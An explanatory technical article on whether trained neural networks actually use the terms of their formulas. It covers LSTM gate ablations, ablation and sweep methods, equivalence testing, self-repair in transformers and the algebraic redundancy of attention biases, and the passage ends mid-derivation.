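# When a trained neural network does not use the terms of its formula

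## How a formula and a trained network can part ways

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the form of the function, including what it multiplies and adds and where it applies nonlinear functions. A training procedure then sets the values of the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters, of which a large network has billions. The procedure runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its outputs are with a single number called the loss, and changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss.

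A network's architecture is the form of its function, and it describes a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters. A trained model is one member of that family. For example, the formula y = ax + b describes every non-vertical line in the plane, and fitting it to data might give a = 0 and b = 4. In that fitted line, y doesn't depend on x, though anyone who had seen only the formula would expect it to.

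Neural networks have many more places where this can happen. A term, meaning any part of the formula such as a parameter, an input, a module or an update step, may have no effect in the trained model, or an effect its designer did not intend. Readers are slow to suspect this, partly because designers name terms after their intended purpose, so published formulas contain a "memory", a "forget gate" and "attention". The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this habit in a 1976 passage that *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes. He wrote that a programmer who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out part of understanding. McDermott was discussing hand-written programs, in which the programmer decides what each line does. In a neural network, training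 sets the individual parameter values, so a name in the formula records what the designer hoped training would produce.

### Some standard parts

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 80 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 80. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

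Most current language models rely on attention, a way of letting each position in a text draw on other positions. In the version that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines, the network computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with every key, divides by the square root of the vectors' length dₖ, and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. That gives positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values under those weights. With the vectors stacked into matrices, the whole operation is

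Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V.

The attention formula does not guarantee a search, although the words "query" and "key" suggest one. If training left every query at zero, all the scores would be zero, the softmax would give every position the same weight, and attention would return the average of the values.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The simplest kind computes its new state hₜ from the old state hₜ₋₁ and the current input xₜ. Such networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the signal that tells an early step how to change passes back through many multiplications and tends to shrink towards nothing. This is the vanishing gradient problem. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell cₜ to deal with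 it:

cₜ = iₜ · nₜ + fₜ · cₜ₋₁

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here nₜ is new content, which a simple recurrent network computes from xₜ and hₜ₋₁. The gates iₜ, fₜ and oₜ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, also computed from xₜ and hₜ₋₁. The input gate iₜ sets how much new content enters the memory, the forget gate fₜ sets how much old memory is kept, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the memory passes into the state. On the usual account, the simple recurrent network models the sequence and the gates keep it trainable.

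### Decorative, redundant, replaceable, repurposed

"The network doesn't use this term" can mean several things. Four words help to distinguish these meanings. Their definitions here are working definitions with no official standing in the field.

- A term is *decorative* if one can change it over the range of interest without changing the trained model's outputs beyond noise.
- A term is *redundant* if other parameters, once adjusted, can reproduce its effect exactly.
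- A term is *replaceable* if a newly trained model without it performs about as well.
- A term is *repurposed* if it affects the outputs, but not in the role that the formula suggests.

To find out whether a term is decorative one has to alter it in the trained model and look at the outputs, either by ablation (removing it or overwriting it with something uninformative) or by sweeping it through a range of values. A small function shows why the words "range of interest" belong in the definition:

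f(x) = x + w · max(0, x − θ)

The second part adds nothing until x passes the threshold θ, and above the threshold it adds w for every further unit of x. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that w = 2 and θ = 3. Every input is below the threshold, so the second part is always zero and f(x) = x. Changing w to −50 or 1,000 would not change the output for any of these inputs, and neither would changing θ to any other value of 1 or more.

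Lowering θ to 0.5 raises the output for x = 1 from 1 to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, while the output for x = 0.4 stays at 0.4. With θ still at 3, an input of x = 4 gives 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. So "w is unused" is incomplete without the inputs and parameter values it covers. For x = 1, the output stays constant as θ goes from 2 to 10 but changes as θ goes from 0 to 1. Testing one parameter at a time can also miss an effect. For the same input, starting from w = 0 and θ = 3, the output doesn't change if only w is raised to 2 or only θ is lowered to 0.5, but it does change if both are.

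Redundancy is a different claim, and we can prove it with algebra. Suppose g(x) = a · b · x, with a = 2 and b = 3. Setting a to zero makes every output zero, so the network does use a. But doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged, and if we fix a at 1 and let b vary, the formula can still express all the same functions. An ablation alone would have made a look indispensable. The algebra, however, only shows what the smaller family of functions can express. Without a, training might take a different path and end at a different function, so a redundant term may not be replaceable.

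Replaceability takes a retraining ablation, in which the experimenter trains a new model without the term and compares it with the original. The LSTM supplies a good example. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, suspected that the recurrent content nₜ, the supposed core of the network, contributed little. They replaced it with a linear function of the current input alone, and they also tried deeper cuts. They kept the training settings that earlier work had tuned for the full LSTM, which if anything favoured the full version. On the Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling benchmark, they measured these perplexities for a medium and a large configuration:

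| Version | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| New content ignores the previous state | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| The same, and no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Neither content nor gates see the previous state | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| No gates (a simple recurrent network) | 140.9 | 126.1 |

The recurrence in the content layer can be replaced here, and the models did slightly better without it. Levy and colleagues found similar results in question answering, parsing and translation, with small losses in some settings. They reported the spread over repeated runs only for the full LSTM (0.3 and 0.2 points in the table's two columns), so differences of about a point among the cut-down versions may be noise.

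The full LSTM may still have relied on its recurrent content weights. The rest of the network adjusted to them during training, so zeroing them afterwards might have ruined its performance. The experiment did not test this, because it compared newly trained models.

Whether a network can do without part of its formula also depends on the task. Some LSTMs have "peephole" connections, which feed the memory cell's contents directly to the gates. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) compared LSTM variants on three datasets, using a random search over training settings for each variant. It found that removing the peepholes made no significant difference, whereas removing the forget gate hurt performance on all three datasets. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, reports from earlier experiments that peepholes help in modelling time series, but not language or biological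 sequences.

Repurposing is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires evidence of both an effect and what the effect is for. The LSTM's gates are a candidate. If they only kept the recurrent content trainable, they should matter little once that content is removed. Levy and colleagues argue that the gates do much of the modelling themselves. Unrolling the memory equation shows that cₜ is a weighted sum of all earlier contents. The weight on step j is the input gate at j multiplied by every later forget gate, so the gates determine how much each earlier word counts.

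The jump to 140.9 without gates is inconclusive, because removing the gates also removes the protection against vanishing gradients, so the usual account predicts a bad result too. The fourth row of the table is better evidence. There, earlier words can affect a layer's output only through the weighted sum, and the perplexity is level with the full LSTM in the medium configuration and about four points worse in the large one. The weighted sum therefore likely accounts for most of the full LSTM's performance too, but this is an inference from smaller models that Levy and colleagues trained separately.

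### One architecture, several algorithms

The question applies to whole networks as well as single terms. When an architecture copies the steps of a known algorithm, the trained model may or may not carry out that algorithm.

Similar networks can learn different procedures. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Earlier researchers had analyzed such a network and found an algorithm now called Clock. The 2023 paper found that trained networks often contain other algorithms, including one it calls Pizza and some more complicated ones, and that some networks run several copies of an algorithm in parallel. Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on a design setting, the relative strength of its attention outputs and linear layers.

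*Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares hand-written and trained weights in the same network architecture. The task is to take two pairs of objects and report whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched, as opposed to one of each. A network with weights written by hand to check each pair and then compare the two answers implements that algorithm by construction. When the network is trained on the task instead, inspecting its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm.

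Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of interpretability. An architecture has *generic algorithmic interpretability* when the same algorithmic reading applies to every network in its family, whatever the parameter values. Their examples include networks whose layers mirror the successive iterations of an optimization algorithm. The description of such a network as "performing sparse inference" is still true after training has changed all its parameter values, but it is uninformative about those values. *Specific algorithmic interpretability* belongs to a particular trained model and requires its parameter values to correspond to explicit operations, so that different values would mean a different algorithm. Ordinary training can preserve the first kind and destroy the second, and Zhang and colleagues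 call the resulting discrepancy the *algorithmic alignment gap*.

As a remedy, they start with parameters that implement a known algorithm exactly, then limit how far training may move them. They support this with a theorem that bounds the gap between error on the training data and error on new data. Under a stability condition, the part of the bound that depends on how far the parameters move is proportional to R/√M, where R is the largest distance the parameters may move from their starting point and M is the number of training examples. They use the bound to guide design and do not compute its value for the networks they trained.

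The test case is the classification of textures, images such as bark or woven cloth in which local structure repeats. The starting algorithm is the scattering transform. It filters the image with wavelets, which are small patches of ripples with a set width and direction, keeps only the strength of each response, filters the result again with broader wavelets, and averages over the image. The averages estimate statistics of whatever process generated the texture. Zhang and colleagues built a convolutional network that computes exactly this transform before training. They first trained a linear classifier on top, then let the filters change as well, along with connections between channels that had started at zero. A penalty with strength λ discouraged movement away from the starting values. For comparison they trained the same architecture from random values, kept the scattering transform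 fixed and trained only the classifier, and ran ScatNet B.A., an existing design that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns how to combine their outputs. The following are test accuracies in percent on two of the four datasets, with the smallest and the full training set:

| Model | DTD, 10% | DTD, all | MinC-2500, 0.2% | MinC-2500, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 11.1 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
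| Fixed scattering | 17.2 | 35.4 | 9.0 | 40.6 |
| Scattering start, λ = 0 | 19.3 | 43.3 | 15.6 | 57.2 |
| Scattering start, λ = 0.1 | 19.3 | 42.3 | 15.8 | 53.3 |
| Scattering start, λ = 1 | 19.1 | 40.8 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| ScatNet B.A. | 6.9 | 21.9 | 15.0 | 69.6 |

Starting from the algorithm helps when data are scarce. With the smallest training sets, a network that began as the scattering transform had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets, although its lead over ScatNet B.A. on MinC-2500 was within the variation between runs. ScatNet B.A. became more accurate on MinC-2500, the dataset that least resembles pure texture, once the models had 1% of the data, and its final lead was more than twelve points.

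The case for restricting the movement is weaker, at least for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report results for 31 combinations of dataset and training-set size, across four datasets. Of the three networks that started from scattering, the one with no penalty was the most accurate in 25 combinations, and the one with the strongest penalty was never the most accurate. (The unpenalised network still trained at a low learning rate, which limits movement to some degree.) The penalty did shrink the difference between training and test accuracy. On the full MinC-2500 set, it fell from 20 points at λ = 0 to 3 points at λ = 1, but this was because training accuracy dropped from about 77% to about 53%, and test accuracy also fell.

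The penalty mainly keeps the network similar to the original algorithm, which was its purpose. A wavelet must average to zero, and Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned filters mostly came close to this, while the filters of the randomly started network clearly did not. They also fitted to each filter the nearest member of the original wavelet family. The fine-tuned filters stayed nearer to the family than randomly started filters that had moved the same distance. The fitted widths, frequencies and directions barely changed with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 they changed substantially on three of the four datasets. The λ = 0 network, which usually classified best, had therefore also moved furthest from its algorithm.

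All of these checks concern the shape of the filters. They are good evidence that the trained network still contains a bank of wavelets, but weaker evidence that it still computes scattering statistics and classifies by them, because fine-tuning also allowed channels to mix, which the classical scattering transform does not do. A filter can keep its shape while later layers use its output differently. To rule that out, one would have to change a filter's width or direction in the fine-tuned network and check whether the predictions change as the scattering algorithm implies. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

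## Testing a term by ablation and by sensitivity sweeps

The wavelet experiment that Zhang and colleagues left out would be one instance of a general five-step procedure. The LSTM's forget gate is a convenient example.

1. *State the role that the formula assigns to the term.* The forget gate is there to discard old memory that no longer matters.
2. *Work out what should happen if the term plays that role.* Suppose a model reads several unrelated articles in a row. If the gate clears the memory between articles, then fixing it at 1 should do most damage just after a boundary. The damage should be worse after the third boundary than after the first, because more stale content has piled up.
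3. *Intervene.* Overwrite the gate with 1 in the trained model and leave everything else alone.
4. *Measure.* Record the loss at each position, since an average over the whole text would hide the pattern from step 2.
5. *Compare the change with noise.* The usual yardstick is how much the same measurement varies between models that differ only in the random numbers behind their training.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but without it the test can show only that the network uses the gate, not what it uses the gate for. If the loss rose by the same amount at every position, the gate would affect the outputs without performing the function it is named for, and the network might have repurposed it.

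### How much training runs differ

Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. To measure how much the loss varies as a result, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs give a rough estimate, but either source of randomness alone seems to produce nearly the whole spread. A difference of 0.008 in loss changes perplexity by about 0.8%.

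The noise between seeds depends heavily on what one measures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from eight seeds and found that accuracies on standard benchmarks varied greatly, even with a fixed data order, while perplexity was relatively stable. Outputs can also differ more than one would expect from the loss. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models from different seeds by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The models' predictions first converged and then diverged, and only the larger models later converged again. So an experimenter who wants to know whether a change to the formula alters a newly trained model's outputs needs to measure the seed noise in the outputs rather than in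 the loss.

Occasionally a run also goes wrong altogether. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers. In a comparison of two runs against two others, one outlier could decide the result.

A trained model gives the same output for the same input, so the only noise in an ablation inside a single model comes from the choice of test examples and any randomness in the replacement value. Repeating the ablation on models trained from other seeds shows whether the finding holds for the architecture as people normally train it or only for one set of parameters.

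### Why "no significant difference" does not establish "no effect"

A standard significance test assumes that the true difference is zero, and rejects that hypothesis if a difference as large as the observed one would then be rare. When the test doesn't reject it, the data are compatible with zero but may also be compatible with a large effect. If there are two runs per version and their spread matches the standard deviation of 0.0082 given above, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in loss extends about 0.035 to either side of the observed value. The test would then miss a version that was truly worse by 0.03, or about 3% in perplexity, roughly half the time.

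An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is too small to matter, instead of assuming no difference until the data show one. The experimenter first fixes a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. The usual method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one with the null hypothesis that the difference is −δ or below and the other that it is δ or above. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

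Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, worked out how many training runs this takes. If s is the standard deviation between runs, each version needs about

n ≥ 2s²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

runs. Here z₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 5% level, and z₂ is 1.282 for an 80% chance of success when the two versions are truly equal. Their case study concerns two ways of training an image model, which they scored by AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The original experiment had two runs per method. The averages were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not certify equivalence at a margin of 0.01. Given the spread between runs, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of certifying it. With s = 0.0080 the formula gives 11 runs per method, and a correction for small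 samples raises this to 12.

The figure of 12 is uncertain because s comes from only four runs. Knopov and Shvai give an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 3,542 for the required number. It is more certain that halving the margin δ quadruples the number of runs, so showing that two versions are almost exactly as good as each other takes many runs. The language models above happen to have nearly the same standard deviation, so showing equivalence within 0.01 of loss would also take about a dozen runs per version.

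The margin has to be fixed in advance, because someone who sets it after seeing the results can choose the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared designs for networks in which a router sends each token to some of many sub-networks. Five of ten pairs of designs counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten did at 0.03. The study also included a different kind of router as a control. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best other design (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), but it would still have counted as equivalent at the study's widest margin, 0.05.

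A claim that a term is decorative or replaceable is a claim of equivalence, so it also needs a margin. That margin should be based on the practical consequences of a difference. In Knopov and Shvai's example, the newer training method was more complicated, and a gain below 0.01 would not have justified adopting it.

### What to put in the term's place

Later layers of a trained model still take the term as an input, so removing it means replacing its value with another. *Zero ablation* sets the term to 0. *Mean ablation* uses its average over a set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its value on another input drawn at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) added *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant a* that minimizes the average loss L(M(x, a), M(x)) between two outputs, where M(x) is the model's normal output and M(x, a) is its output with the term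 held at a.

None of the four replacements carries information about the current input, but they can do very different amounts of damage. Li and Janson distinguish two causes of this damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the term carried. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input like a different one or puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

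A small example shows the difference. Suppose a term h equals 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the rest. One network outputs h itself. Another outputs (h − 10)², which is always 1. The average squared errors after ablation are:

| Output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (h − 10)² | 9,801 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first network's output depends on whether h is 9 or 11, and losing that information adds at least 1 to the error. Anything above 1 in the first row is spoofing. The second network's output is the same for both values, so ablating h loses no information. Zero ablation still gives a huge error there, because h is never near zero in normal operation. Mean ablation is also misleading for this network, because h never takes its average value of 10.

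Resample ablation at least uses real values, but they carry information about the wrong input, which doubles the error in the first row. It is also noisy, so one has to average over many replacement values.

Optimal ablation does the least damage of any replacement that ignores the input, provided the search finds the best constant. (Li and Janson search by gradient descent, starting from the mean.) But this can make a term look less important than it is. If a term always equals 7, the best constant is 7 and the replacement does no damage, although setting the term to 0 might ruin the model. Similarly, if a component signals that a text is French and all the test texts are French, a constant can replace it perfectly. Mean and resample ablation have the same problem if the experimenter computes the replacements from those texts. Adversarial ablation, which a later section describes, instead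 looks for replacements that do as much damage as possible.

Li and Janson compared the ablation methods in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". They ablated the model's feedforward blocks and its attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side in each attention layer. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resample ablation. They argue that the remainder, which is most of the damage under each older method, is spoofing, or harm done by the replacement itself. A ranking of components by zero ablation could therefore be very inaccurate.

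### Training without the term

Ablating a term in a finished model shows whether that model uses it, but finding out whether training needs the term requires retraining without it. A finished model may depend on a term that a newly trained one can do without, as with the LSTM's recurrent content. Conversely, a term may help early in training and later go unused, so that ablating it at the end has no effect but leaving it out from the start gives a worse model.

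A retraining ablation can also be unfair. If the training settings suit the full architecture, the reduced version may do badly only because it needs a different learning rate. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* guards against this by running a separate random search for each version. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change, on three tasks: classifying short slices of recorded speech by sound, turning pen strokes into text, and predicting the next step in Bach chorales. For each of the 27 combinations of version and task, they drew 200 random settings of the layer size, learning rate, momentum (which carries over part of earlier parameter updates) and input noise. The resulting 5,400 training runs took about 15 years of processor time.

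They then took the 20 runs in each group that did best on validation data and compared their average test performance with the standard LSTM's, using a significance test corrected for eight comparisons.

| Change to the standard LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No output activation (the tanh applied to the memory) | worse | worse | worse |
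| No input gate | worse | worse | no significant difference |
| No output gate | worse | worse | no significant difference |
| No input activation | worse | worse | no significant difference |
| Forget gate set to 1 minus input gate | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| No peepholes | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
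| Extra connections between gates | no significant difference | no significant difference | worse |

The "worse" entries are good evidence that training benefits from those parts, because the settings were searched separately for each variant. The entries for no significant difference are weaker evidence of no effect, because the study didn't define how small a difference would count as negligible. Also, the 20 runs in each group had different settings, so their spread reflects both the settings and seed noise.

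A retraining ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Greff and colleagues suggest that the output activation matters because it keeps a growing memory from destabilizing training. This would explain why a related network, the gated recurrent unit, works without one. It ties its two gates together, which also bounds the memory. The explanation is plausible, but comparing error rates doesn't test it. Testing it would require intervening on the size of the memory.

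### Sweeps

An ablation replaces a term in one way, whereas a sweep moves it through a range of values and records the output at each. This shows the shape of the response as well as its size. The simplest sweep varies one term and holds everything else at its trained value.

A gradient is a local version of a sensitivity sweep. It gives the slope of the output at the term's current value, and training software computes it for all parameters at once. In the threshold example from the previous section, f(x) = x + w · max(0, x − θ), the gradient with respect to θ is zero at θ = 3 for every input between 0 and 1, but lowering θ to 0.5 changes the output for inputs above 0.5.

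For a model that outputs probabilities, the Fisher information F does a similar job. It is the average of (∂ ln p(y|x) / ∂θ)² over the inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions. If θ changes by a small amount ε, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½Fε². Suppose a model's predicted probability of rain is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with θ = 10. The model is almost certain of rain, and F is about 0.000045. For a drop in θ from 10 to 0, the approximation predicts a divergence of about 0.002. The actual divergence is 0.69, because the model has gone from near-certainty to a coin toss. A low Fisher value says that small changes to a parameter do little, and nothing about large ones. (A later section uses a measure based on Fisher information for single weights in a small language model.)

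Varying one term at a time also misses joint effects, as the threshold example showed. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a standard remedy. Treat the terms X₁, …, Xₖ as independent random quantities with chosen distributions, and let Y be the output. The first-order index of Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To compute it, one fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the output over all the other terms, and looks at how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The total-effect index is

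Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the terms except Xᵢ. One now fixes everything else, looks at how much the output still varies with Xᵢ, and averages over the settings of the other terms. The total-effect index includes every interaction in which Xᵢ takes part.

First-order and total indices can disagree completely. Let Y = X₁ · X₂, where the two terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then E[Y | X₁] = X₁ · E[X₂] = 0 for every X₁. This conditional mean has no variance, so S₁ = 0, and S₂ = 0 by symmetry. But Var(Y) = E[X₁²] · E[X₂²] = 1, and for a fixed X₂ the variance of Y is X₂², which averages to 1. So T₁ = 1, and T₂ = 1 by symmetry. The output depends on both terms, but only through their interaction, which the first-order indices leave out. A one-at-a-time sweep starting from X₁ = X₂ = 0 would also show no change in Y.

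The indices depend on the input distributions as well as the formula. If X₂ has mean 1 instead of 0, with variance still 1, then Var(Y) = 2 and E[Y | X₁] = X₁, so S₁ rises from 0 to ½ and T₂ falls to ½, though the formula is the same. A decorative term should have a total-effect index of zero, which means the output doesn't respond to the term at any typical setting within the chosen ranges.

Greff and colleagues applied a decomposition of the same family to their 5,400 runs. They fitted a forest of 100 regression trees to predict test performance from the training settings, then split the variance of the predictions into contributions from single settings and from interactions. The learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variance on every task, followed by layer size and input noise. Interactions accounted for between 5% and 20%, and momentum for less than 1%. The results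 for the learning rate and momentum both depend on the set-up. The learning rate ranged over four orders of magnitude, which leaves room for many bad values. The software also automatically scaled the learning rate down as momentum went up, which Greff and colleagues note may be why momentum appeared not to matter.

### Backups and self-repair

Interactions are especially awkward for ablations when one part can stand in for another. Consider

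f(x) = max(a · x, b · x), with a = b = 1 and x positive.

Suppose a network computes max(ax, bx), where x is positive and a and b were both trained to 1, so the output is x. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output unchanged because the other part still supplies x, but setting both to zero gives 0. Each parameter has no effect between 0 and 1 as long as the other keeps its trained value, so single ablations can't show that both parts can be removed. A sweep of both parameters does show that they affect the output. If a and b vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a first-order index of 0.4 and a total-effect index of 0.6.

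Something like this happens in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Three attention heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one as the difference between their logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The difference was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28. Eight other heads, previously identified as backups, made up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

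Researchers call this self-repair, and it occurs in more than one task. In a transformer, every attention head and layer adds its output to a running total, which the model finally converts into logits. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component directly contributes to a given token's logit, called its direct effect, and compare this with how much the logit falls when they ablate the component. The two would be equal if later components didn't react to the ablation.

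In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) resample-ablated one layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late feedforward layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

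Ablating whole layers on factual prompts is a narrow test of self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary training text in several model families. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Later components might compensate for almost none of the loss of a head on one token and overcompensate for the same head on the next.

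Part of the effect needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its own size (a step called LayerNorm). Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and only the divisor reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

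Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small model, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit that the head had been supporting.

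A second mechanism is the release of suppression. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of GPT-2 small's self-repair on the Mary and John task to two heads that work like this.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism is the single explanation. They point out that an ablation tests only one level of damage, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when a signal disappears from a component that was opposing the signal all along. A sweep can distinguish them, because a backup would show no response up to some level of damage and then a rise, while constant opposition would show a straight line.

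They ran this sweep on four language models judging statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict, and they moved the signal in those neurons in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). Each later component's contribution was close to a straight line, own + γλ, where "own" is its contribution at λ = 0 and γ is the slope. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the signal in the undamaged model and opposed it less as it weakened. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

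This is good evidence that much apparent repair is a release of opposition, but weaker evidence that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 52 components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so they are not a fair sample of what reacts to an ablation. More than one mechanism could also produce a component's straight-line response. Other results suggest a mixture. *Copy Suppression* found that the other backup heads in GPT-2 small work in a qualitatively different way from the two suppressing ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads, one after another, from a model with 410 million parameters. Suppression fell almost to zero, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but the backup heads' net contribution also grew.

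A small effect from a single ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant in a large language model. Gong and colleagues prove that better measurements of single components in the intact model can't solve this problem. In a case they construct, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score based on these can distinguish them. Their own method first removes a known set of components, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects grow. On the Mary and John task, this ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best intact-model score they tried. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the method was picking up backups for the name movers in particular.

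The method requires knowing what to remove first. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The name movers are one of those triples, and Gong and colleagues could start with them because earlier researchers had already analyzed this task by hand.

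## Attention biases, query weights and normalization gains that algebra makes redundant

For a few terms, algebra shows whether a network could do without them, so there is no need to search through ablations. Three examples in transformers are the bias that attention adds to its keys, the weights that produce its queries, and the gains in the normalization layers. All three are redundant, though the proof for query weights needs conditions that ordinary transformers don't fully meet. Only the key bias is also decorative, and models trained without the gains perform slightly worse.

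### Biases on keys, queries and values

Attention multiplies the input vector xᵢ at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Many implementations also add a learned constant vector, or bias, to each:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q + b_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K + b_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V + b_V.

Leaving aside the division by √dₖ, the score of key j for query i is

qᵢ · kⱼ = qᵢ · (xⱼW_K) + qᵢ · b_K.

The last part doesn't depend on j, so the key bias adds the same number c to all of a query's scores. The softmax then cancels it:

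e^(sⱼ + c) / Σₘ e^(sₘ + c) = e^c · e^(sⱼ) / (e^c · Σₘ e^(sₘ)) = e^(sⱼ) / Σₘ e^(sₘ).

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If we add 5 to both scores, the weights stay the same. The added number, c, differs between queries, but this doesn't matter because the softmax handles each query's scores separately.

A query bias adds b_Q · kⱼ to the score of key j. This term differs from key to key, so it does not cancel in the softmax, and it makes a head favour certain keys whatever the query is. For example, if two keys have scores of 2 and 1, and the bias adds 0 to the first and 1 to the second, both weights become 0.5. The query bias may still be redundant. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that, without normalization, the query weights can reproduce its effect if the input has a component with the same value at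 every position.

A value bias passes straight through. The attention weights αᵢⱼ for a query sum to one, so

Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼW_V + b_V.

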